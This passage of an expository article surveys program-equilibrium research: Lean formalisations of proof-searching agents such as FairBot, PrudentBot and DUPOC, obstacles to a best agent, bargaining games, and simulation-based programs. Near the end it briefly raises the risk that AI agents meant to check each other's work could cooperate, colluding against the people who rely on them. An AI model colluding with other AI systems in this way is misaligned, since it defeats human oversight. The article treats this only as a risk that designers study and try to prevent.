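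For a single match between two modal agents, a Lean proof only makes us more certain of the moves, which the table already gives. Proof assistants are more useful for theorems about all agents of some kind, such as the theorem about rank-0 agents that cooperate with FairBot. A GL prover can confirm such a theorem only one formula at a time.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), brought proof budgets into Lean. Levine credits this work to Duclaux and colleagues as well. The Lean library contains nine programs, which make 45 pairs, counting each program's match with itself. People wrote a machine-checked proof of the outcome for every pair.

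The researchers built a pipeline of AI agents on top of the library. A user describes a strategy in ordinary language, and the pipeline produces a Lean theorem about how the strategy plays, with a proof that Lean has checked. In a test, the pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes (89%) without human help.

A person had already proved each of the five failed statements, so none was an open problem. The test was also easier than new research in one respect, because all 45 statements were known to be true. Someone who adds a new program doesn't know the outcome in advance, and the tools may not determine it for some pairs of programs.

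The pipeline translates strategies into Lean and writes proofs about them. The kernel rejects faulty proofs, but if the pipeline mistranslates a strategy, the kernel can accept a correct proof about the wrong program, just as the Haskell program gives a correct answer about the wrong agent when someone misplaces a "not". People had already written the programs for the 45 known theorems and could compare the pipeline's versions with them, but when a strategy is new, someone has to read the Lean version and decide whether it matches the description.

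### The larger development

The framework that Duclaux and colleagues published in November 2026 is much larger. It covers the proof system S, the transposition argument and the results about PrudentBot and DIMCID with limited budgets. It has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, contains no "sorry", and adds no axioms to the three standard ones of Lean. Development took about two months:

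| Step | Days with changes saved | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| System S, proof lengths, program codes, and the bounded Löb theorem with one fact still assumed | 4 | 23,000 |
| Proof of the assumed fact | 5 | 96,000 |
| Matches among twelve programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about their opponents | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

The authors designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall architecture. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable models wrote most of the Lean code. The authors also used AI models to check mathematical arguments and help write the paper, but not to propose hypotheses, interpret the experiments or set the research direction.

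The code grew by more than 2,500 lines a day on average, so people could hardly have written it or read it closely as it appeared. Duclaux and colleagues accept this because they trust nothing an agent writes until the kernel has checked it. They argue that once the kernel has checked a proof, it doesn't matter where the proof came from.

*Tau Ceti*, an explicitly experimental general library of formal mathematics from Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, requires a similar division of labour. People direct and review the plans, and AI systems write and maintain everything else, subject to adversarial review.

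### One lemma, 96,000 lines

About 60% of the code by Duclaux and colleagues proves what they call bounded inner necessitation. This means that S can verify a proof of ℓ symbols with a proof of its own whose length is at most a polynomial in ℓ, and that S can prove that this holds in general. The bounded Löb theorem depends on this fact. The first step of the development assumed the fact, and so showed only that two copies of DUPOC cooperate if it holds. The second step proved it, which made the cooperation result independent of that assumption.

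The fact looks routine on paper because verifying a proof is mechanical and S can describe the verification line by line. A formal version has to bound how much each part of the verification adds to the proof's length, down to reading a formula's code and substituting a term for a variable. Saitou and Noguchi's shortcut for the second incompleteness theorem doesn't remove this work, because it relies on the completeness theorem, which doesn't provide the bound on proof length needed here.

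For the same reason, the threshold for DUPOC against CooperateBot is unknown. The Lean proof shows that a large enough k exists, but no one has computed one.

### Sixty-nine matches decided and nine left open

The twelve programs fall into three groups. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Four programs simulate their opponent against one or more test players. TitForTatBot, for example, copies whatever the opponent does against CooperateBot, and DBot does the opposite of whatever the opponent does against DefectBot. The remaining six search for proofs: DUPOC, CUPOD, CIMCIC, DIMDID, CupodTrollBot, and a second, similar troll that defects only against DUPOC. DIMDID defects if it can prove that its own defection implies the opponent's.

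The development by Duclaux and colleagues decides the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairs formed from twelve programs. For the other nine, it proves that the outcome depends on whether S can certify a failed search within the budget, which is the question behind the bounded consistency problem.

All nine undecided pairs involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, the only two of the twelve agents that need to find a proof before they cooperate. DUPOC against DBot is a simple example. DBot simulates DUPOC against DefectBot, where DUPOC's search fails and DUPOC defects. DBot does the opposite and cooperates. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that DBot cooperates, which requires proving within budget k that its own search with budget k fails against DefectBot. If such a proof fits within the budget, both cooperate, and otherwise DUPOC defects while DBot cooperates.

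Each undecided pair still has a complete Lean proof, because its theorem gives one outcome if a short enough proof exists and another if none does. The kernel can check this without determining which case holds. When Duclaux and colleagues need a single table of outcomes for further calculations, they assume that no short enough proof exists, label the affected entries, and repeat the calculations under the opposite assumption.

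### What a reader still has to inspect

The kernel rejects wrong proofs. It would have rejected any proof of the published answer that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot for large budgets, because no correct proof exists. But the kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. Levine gives the hypothetical example of an AI tool for inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

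To judge the results of Duclaux and colleagues, a reader doesn't need to go through 159,000 lines. The proofs can stay unread, but the definitions on which the theorems' meaning depends can't. The authors list ten:

| Definition | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Language and theory | The axioms of S |
| Proof length | How many symbols a proof counts as having |
| The box | The arithmetical formula for "has a proof of at most k symbols" |
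| Program codes | Which number stands for which program |
| Names of programs | How a sentence refers to a program |
| Names of formulas | How a sentence refers to a formula inside a box |
| Templates | How a search condition becomes a formula with open slots |
| The guard | The exact sentence that a program searches for |
| Substitution | How simulated programs refer to the players in the outer match |
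| The evaluator | What a program plays |

One file in the published code restates all ten and goes through the main theorems. Lean compares the restatements with the originals whenever it compiles the code, so the two can't diverge.

Much can depend on how proof length is defined. In Foundation, a proof is a tree, and each node has a set of formulas. Duclaux and colleagues count one unit for each node, plus every symbol in its set and the terms supplied as examples when a step proves a "there exists" statement. A formula that stays in the set for ten steps therefore counts ten times, so a limit of k symbols allows a shorter argument than k characters would on paper.

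This way of counting gives every symbol the same weight, which the transposition argument needs. It also ensures that only finitely many proofs fit within any budget. If the definition left out the sets of formulas and the example terms, infinitely many proofs could have the same small length, and no program could search through them all. Lean would accept that definition, but theorems using it would not describe programs that anyone could run.

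The evaluator needs similar care, because programs that simulate each other may never finish. Duclaux and colleagues give each run a limited amount of "fuel" and define a program's move as the one it returns for some amount of fuel. They prove that adding fuel never changes a move once a program has returned one. A reader has to check that this definition accurately describes running a program, and that the guard for DUPOC really is "the opponent cooperates with me".

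The ten definitions rely on Foundation's definitions of formulas, proofs and PA, which Duclaux and colleagues take as given. Readers have to trust those definitions or inspect them too, and they also have to trust Lean's kernel and its three axioms. Informal arguments that FairBot is unexploitable assume that PA proves only true statements. In the library, the corresponding fact about S is a theorem rather than an assumption, because Lean's logic is strong enough to prove that the natural numbers satisfy all of S's axioms.

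Lean also makes it harder to confuse truth with provability, as several readers of Slepnev's 2010 post did. Duclaux and colleagues single out three claims that are easy to mix up:

- φ has no proof of at most k symbols;
- ¬φ has a proof of at most k symbols;
- S proves that φ has no proof of at most k symbols.

S is reliable, so if it proves ¬φ, or proves that the search for φ fails, then φ has no proof of at most k symbols. Conversely, if φ has no such proof, S can prove this by checking every candidate, though not always within k symbols. But S may have no proof of ¬φ. Each of these claims is a different expression in Lean, which rejects a proof that replaces one with another without justification. The person who states the theorem still has to choose the right claim.

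### When a theorem's name is not enough

A theorem's short name can also omit a condition. In the development by Duclaux and colleagues, the statement of `outcome_DupocBot_vs_CupodBot` begins with `.universal`, which means that the outcome holds for every budget k. Other theorems of the same form begin with `.eventual`, which means that the outcome is guaranteed only for sufficiently large k. The theorem on DUPOC's cooperation with itself is one of these, so it doesn't establish what two copies with a budget of, say, a million symbols would do. An automatic check ensures that every outcome theorem follows this format, so readers can at least find the condition at the start of the statement.

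A subtler case in Foundation is the theorem `T ⊢ B.con`, where `B.con` is the library's name for the consistency statement ¬B⊥. It does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because Saitou and Noguchi prove it for a different kind of provability formula, named after the logician J. Barkley Rosser. The usual example counts a sentence as provable only if it has a proof and its negation has no smaller one. With a formula of this kind, whenever T refutes a sentence σ, T also proves ¬Bσ. T refutes ⊥, so it proves ¬B⊥.

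As long as T is consistent, the usual Rosser formula B is true of the same sentences as the ordinary provability formula, so an agent that searched for proofs in Rosser's sense would get the same results. But Löb's theorem fails for B, because T proves B⊥ → ⊥ without proving ⊥. If a library defined □ as B, the standard argument that two FairBots cooperate would therefore fail.

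## Choosing what counts as a good agent

A table gives the outcome of any match between two modal agents, and a prover can decide whether a modal agent is unexploitable. Neither result determines which agent a player should submit. Barasz and colleagues point out that no agent scores as well as possible against every opponent. For any agent X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. With Howard's payoffs, any program other than X that always defects gets 3 points against this opponent, while X gets at most 1.

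That opponent recognises X by its code, which no modal agent can do. Barasz and colleagues therefore asked whether some agent is best among modal agents and found three obstacles.

### Three obstacles to a best agent

An opponent can reward or punish an agent for what it does in some other match. TrollBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot passes this test. FairBot and PrudentBot fail it, because PA does not prove □⊥, which is their move against DefectBot. The agent with the formula □¬q, which cooperates when PA proves that its opponent defects, does best of all:

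| Agent | Its move against DefectBot | TrollBot's move against it | Its move against TrollBot | Its points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | 2 |
| FairBot | D | D | D | 1 |
| PrudentBot | D | D | D | 1 |
| □¬q | C | C | D | 3 |

A similar troll exists for any two modal agents X and Y that make different moves against some modal agent W. For a large enough n, PA+n proves what X does against W. An agent that cooperates if and only if PA+n proves that its opponent makes the same move as X against W will cooperate with X and defect against Y. X then gets at least 2 points and Y at most 1. Another troll cooperates with Y and defects against X, so neither agent scores at least as well as the other against every modal opponent.

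JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot, but against a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code, FairBot gets 2 points and JustBot gets 0. A comparison limited to modal opponents leaves out this difference, so it must rate JustBot as highly as FairBot.

The last obstacle is that every modal agent can look only a limited number of levels down the table. WaitFairBot comes in a version for each number K. It cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. The consistency condition is true, but it holds only from level K + 1 on. For K = 2, the matches against the ordinary FairBot and a FairBot that searches in PA+3 are:

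| Level | FairBot | WaitFairBot's reply | FairBot with PA+3 | WaitFairBot's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D | C | D |
| 1 | D | D | C | D |
| 2 | D | D | C | D |
| 3 | D | D | C | C |
| 4 | D | D | C | C |

The FairBot with PA+3 ignores the levels at which WaitFairBot is still waiting, so the two cooperate. But when K = 3, it fails in the same way as the ordinary FairBot. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They only sketch a proof, because a full one made the section too long.

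The table gives a short proof. Up to level K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone, just like DefectBot. A modal agent's move at level K depends only on what its opponent does at lower levels, so it makes the same move against both. If its move against DefectBot has settled on D by then, it also defects against WaitFairBot at level K. WaitFairBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates from level K onward, so it never cooperates with this agent.

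The published sketch's stronger conclusion, that the other agent defects too, is not always true. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot, but it cooperates with every WaitFairBot and gets exploited.

CooperateBot, by contrast, gets 2 points from every WaitFairBot. Modal UDT has a similar limitation. It gets the best outcome in any given provably extensional problem if its proof system is strong enough, but no single proof system is strong enough for all such problems.

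Barasz and colleagues left open the possibility of a useful notion of optimality. They suggested that a slightly larger class of agents, such as one that allows quantifiers over agents, might avoid some of the obstacles. However, quantifiers generally remove the decidability that makes modal agents easy to study.

### The case for PrudentBot

If no agent is best against everyone, the choice depends on which opponents a player expects to meet. Barasz and colleagues expect some agents whose moves ignore predictions about others, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and some whose moves depend on such predictions, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They do not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, though they had no formal account of what "naturally" means here. Against the opponents they expect, PrudentBot is never worse than FairBot and once better:

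| Opponent | FairBot's points | PrudentBot's points |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |
| □□q | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot leads 8 points to 7 over the first four rows. The last row adds □□q, the agent from *is there only one fairbot* that PrudentBot defects against, and ties the totals at 9 points each. PrudentBot's advantage therefore depends on how common unconditional cooperators are compared with agents like □□q.

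PrudentBot's advantage comes entirely from exploiting CooperateBot, which some readers find objectionable. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a 2026 forum post, restates Payor's version of FairBot in terms of betrayal. A player betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player defects if and only if it cannot rule out that its opponent will betray it. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone, whereas PrudentBot betrays CooperateBot. The post accepts that PrudentBot does better, since a fair player isn't playing to win.

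Barasz and colleagues answer that people are too quick to think of CooperateBot as a person. They give the example of someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate into a form that puts its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the patient should cooperate in return by infecting friends.

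They add that negotiating with the virus might make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. They also note that if the patient cared about the virus's welfare as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. So the reply covers opponents that cooperate unconditionally and whose welfare does not matter to the player. A player who cares about a trusting opponent should include that in the payoffs before choosing an agent.

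### The test against DefectBot

Even some people who want to exploit CooperateBot dislike how PrudentBot identifies it. Commenters on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* called its test of how the opponent plays against DefectBot "hacky", because a player wants to know whether the opponent would punish a defection in the current match.

The test can pass programs that PrudentBot would do better to exploit and fail programs it would do better to cooperate with. A program that cooperates with everyone except DefectBot, which it recognises by its code, passes the test, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2 points when it could have defected and got 3. A FairBot modified to always cooperate with DefectBot fails the test, even though that exception doesn't apply to its match with PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore defects, the modified FairBot defects in return, and each gets 1 point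 instead of 2.

The test is difficult to replace because, by a theorem, no rank-0 agent can both defect against CooperateBot and reach mutual cooperation with FairBot. This rules out SharkBot, the Payor-style PrudentBot and the two-search agent from *Yet More Modal Combat* as full substitutes. A modal replacement has to consult some third player, and the objection then applies to that player. One commenter suggested testing whether the opponent "doesn't cooperate with every bot", but this test quantifies over agents.

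Another objection is that PrudentBot defects when its search runs out of time, because it defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. A weak prover will therefore defect against opponents that are too complicated for it. A commenter preferred SharkBot's approach of defecting only after finding evidence that the opponent will tolerate it, so that a failed search leads to cooperation.

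This approach does not work for the simplest modal version, an agent that cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and does not prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Its formula is □q ∧ ¬□d. At level 0 every boxed formula is true, including □d, so the agent defects. FairBot therefore defects from level 1 on, and both agents end up defecting. For FairBot to cooperate, PA would have to prove that it does not prove that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, and PA cannot prove this.

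One proposal in the same discussion compares proof lengths instead. The agent looks for a proof that its cooperation leads to mutual cooperation, and for a proof that it can defect while the opponent cooperates. If it finds the proof of mutual cooperation first, it keeps looking for the other, up to a limit that depends on the length of the proof it found. The extra search is meant to detect a CooperateBot whose code happens to make mutual cooperation easier to prove. The limit is meant to let an honest opponent check, with a bounded amount of work, that the agent will not switch to defecting.

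The proposer had not checked whether this works. It cannot be tested with the table, because GL does not represent proof lengths. With proof budgets, the opponent would again have to prove that a search fails, which is the step that leaves the bounded PrudentBot's cooperation undecided.

The Kripke-frames post gives up on writing modal formulas directly and instead imagines an agent in two parts, a "quant" that proves statements about what each action would lead to and a "manager" that acts on them. A prudent manager cooperates only if the quant reports that the opponent will do whatever the agent does. The algorithm comes first, and a modal formula might later describe it.

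### Games with more than one good outcome

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for two proof-searching agents to agree on. Many other games have several outcomes that both players would accept, and the players may rank them differently. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but do not help solve that problem.

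Suppose two players can each choose A, B or "walk away". Both gain if they both choose A or both choose B, but player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B. Player 1's program chooses A if PA proves that the opponent chooses A. Otherwise it chooses B if PA proves that the opponent chooses B, and if that fails too, it walks away. Player 2's program is the same except that it tries B first. The table method extends to three actions:

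| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | walk away | walk away |
| 3 | walk away | walk away |

Both programs would accept either agreement, but they reach neither. If both tried A first, they would choose A at every level. A program that always chooses A also gets A against player 2's program, so insisting on one agreement works unless the opponent insists on the other. Provability logic determines the result for each pair of programs, but the players still have to decide what to demand.

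Mennen (2017) extended the definition of modal agents to arbitrary finite games in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*. An agent has one formula for each action, and GL must prove that exactly one of them holds. Mennen then asked whether the resulting games always have good equilibria, as the Prisoner's Dilemma does when one player submits FairBot and the other PrudentBot.

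Some games between modal agents have no equilibrium at all. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If one player picks a modal agent at random, with any probabilities, some finite set of agents accounts for, say, 99% of the probability. Each agent in that set eventually settles on a choice in the table. The other player can submit an agent that, at each level, plays the winning reply to the choice its opponent made one level earlier, and stops updating after some late level. Once the opponent has settled, this agent has the winning reply, so it beats every agent in the finite set. Since either player can win almost every time against a known strategy, no pair of strategies is stable.

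A different problem arises when exploiting the other player becomes very valuable. Mennen considered a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 3. Two PrudentBots still form an equilibrium and get 2 points each. But if the players could take turns exploiting each other, they would average 5. Four modal agents achieve this without any communication:

| | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
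| **X₁** | X₁ exploits Y₁ | Y₂ exploits X₁ |
| **X₂** | Y₁ exploits X₂ | X₂ exploits Y₂ |

Player 1 picks X₁ or X₂ at random, and player 2 picks Y₁ or Y₂. At level 0, where PA is inconsistent, X₁ cooperates and X₂ defects. Y₁ cooperates if its opponent cooperates at level 0, and Y₂ cooperates if its opponent defects at level 0. Because the situation at level 0 never occurs, player 1 can use it to send a random signal without giving anything up.

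These four agents are not in equilibrium, because player 2 would do better with DefectBot, which exploits both X₁ and X₂. Mennen constructed an equilibrium in which the players average 5 points each, but they must choose at random from infinitely many agents of ever higher rank. With any limit on rank, neither player can get more than 2 points in equilibrium.

Mennen also let the agents themselves randomise, with conditions such as "PA proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least one half". The table still decides these matches if the conditions are polynomial inequalities and the probabilities are algebraic numbers (roots of nonzero polynomials with integer coefficients). Every game then has an equilibrium, which solves the problem with matching pennies. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, however, every equilibrium with agents of limited rank leaves both players worse off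 than they could be. It remained open whether unlimited rank always allows an equilibrium without this defect. Mennen had worried that modal combat might be a "one-act pony" that works only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and was unsure what to make of the results.

Some conflicts remain with any kind of agent. If three pirates divide ten coins by majority vote, any two can gain by agreeing to cut out the third, even if the pirates submit programs.

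### The turn to logical inductors

LaVictoire praised Mennen's post but doubted that the subject was worth developing further. He considered modal combat "increasingly deprecated" compared with studying decision theory with logical inductors, partly because of problems like those Mennen had found. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, often long before it finds a proof, and revises them as it computes. An agent that uses one can act on a well-supported guess, whereas a modal agent has to treat all unproved statements alike.

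Using probabilities did not remove the difficulties with Löb's theorem. In Demski's Troll Bridge, the agent that weighs expected gains and losses still refuses to cross. Research on programs that read each other's code still relies on proof search, which is used by the agents that Critch, Dennis and Russell studied in 2022 and by the main programs in the 2026 Lean development by Duclaux and colleagues. The table method does not carry over to logical inductors, because their probabilities depend on how long they have run, and GL cannot express that. Replacing modal agents with a more realistic kind of reasoning therefore means losing the procedure that settles every match.

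### Programs that simulate their opponents

Another alternative is to exchange code but simulate the opponent instead of proving things about it. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this approach more practical. It is easy to implement, and it works even if the opponent is a large neural network, which it may be impossible to prove anything about. Like modal agents, such programs respond identically to opponents that behave identically.

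The drawback of the ε-grounded program is a small chance of being exploited, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector. DefectBot therefore gets 1 + 3ε points on average against the program. This exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation if ε is above 2/3, so cooperation is a best reply only if ε is at most 2/3.

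Whether a simulating program and a proof-searching one cooperate depends on the proof-searching agent:

- With FairBot, they cooperate by Löb's theorem.
- With CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's, they cooperate without Löb's theorem. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC, so the implication follows directly from its code.
- With the original PrudentBot, they don't cooperate, because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the test.

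Oesterheld fixes the last case by relaxing PrudentBot's test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of the four kinds of program cooperate, and each pair is an equilibrium. The change is minor, but making it required anticipating this kind of opponent.

The ε-grounded program also has a problem with more than two players. If it simulates both opponents in a three-player game with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. For ε below 1/2 this is more than one, so there is a positive probability that the simulations never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number of imaginary earlier rounds. It then simulates all players in those rounds and responds to their moves as if the game had been repeated. It controls the random numbers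 that the simulated programs receive so that each has fewer rounds left to simulate.

If all programs can read the same random numbers, this design achieves essentially everything that Tennenholtz's equilibria do, without comparing code. Any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach together is possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. The players still have to choose which of these outcomes to aim for, so the bargaining problem remains.

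Without shared random numbers, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain some cooperative outcomes. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If several pirates defect, only the first two in numerical order get 14, so pirates 1 and 2 can punish pirate 3 by defecting too. The only effective way to punish pirate 1 or 2 is for both other pirates to hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. If the programs draw their random numbers separately, one of the other pirates' programs may detect a defection that the other misses, and a single lawyer achieves nothing. Pirate 1 can then get more than 10 on average by defecting three quarters of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared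 random numbers, under a mild condition that rules out programs that punish by not halting.

### From the model to real players

People who enter such games often use much cruder methods than proofs or simulations. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, host Daniel Filan recalled an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which many programs just searched the opponent's code for text that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan thought this did not quite make sense on reflection, but such tricks could be better than nothing for programs with little computing power.

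The theory also assumes that each player sees the other's exact program. Duclaux and colleagues call this "a strong descriptive assumption" and study programs that receive only a probability distribution over possible opponents. Their version of DUPOC adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove cooperative, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. This agent is exploitable. If the threshold is 0.8 and it assigns 0.9 to a provably cooperative program and 0.1 to DefectBot, it cooperates even when the opponent is DefectBot.

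They also prove that partial information about an opponent's program can be worthless. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent and makes whatever move the player wants. Then the only equilibria in which neither player picks a program at random are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs has this weakness if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in a simulated population where successful programs spread.

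Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning. They are interested in AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. If these agents cooperated, they would be colluding against the people who rely on them. A designer of such a system may want agents that fail to cooperate, and could try to prevent cooperation by limiting what the agents know about each other.

Neural networks also differ from modal agents in that nobody writes their behaviour down as a condition to prove. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers. Each player's probability of cooperating depends on its own number and, with a weight γ, on the opponent's. Each player then adjusts its own number step by step to increase its own payoff. If both start with even odds of cooperating, they move towards cooperation when γ is above a threshold, which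 is 1/2 for Howard's payoffs. But the players cannot choose γ, so neither can stop responding to the other, as a player who submits DefectBot does. In experiments, a small neural network that had to learn this dependence from scratch did not reliably find the cooperative solution. Todorov and colleagues describe their models as "intentionally idealized", with full access to the opponent's parameters, two players and a single round.

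Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They considered it artificial that their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability and run computations that may be intractable. They thought this setup only slightly resembles people reading each other's intentions, and that governments and companies might be closer analogues, though not straightforward ones. They described their theorems as "only a demonstration that it is possible" for a more advanced approach to decision theory to work.

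This is a good defence against the charge that the model is unrealistic. The dominance argument was supposed to show that rational players must defect, and one precise setting in which unexploitable agents cooperate shows that this conclusion depends on the rules of the game. The defence gives less support to any particular agent, since CliqueBot had already shown that such cooperation is possible. The argument for FairBot or PrudentBot over CliqueBot is that they can cooperate with programs their designers did not foresee, and this ability matters most outside the idealized setting. With the explicit bound on proof length that Levine asks for, designers would know how long their agents need to search, but they would still have to choose what the agents search for.
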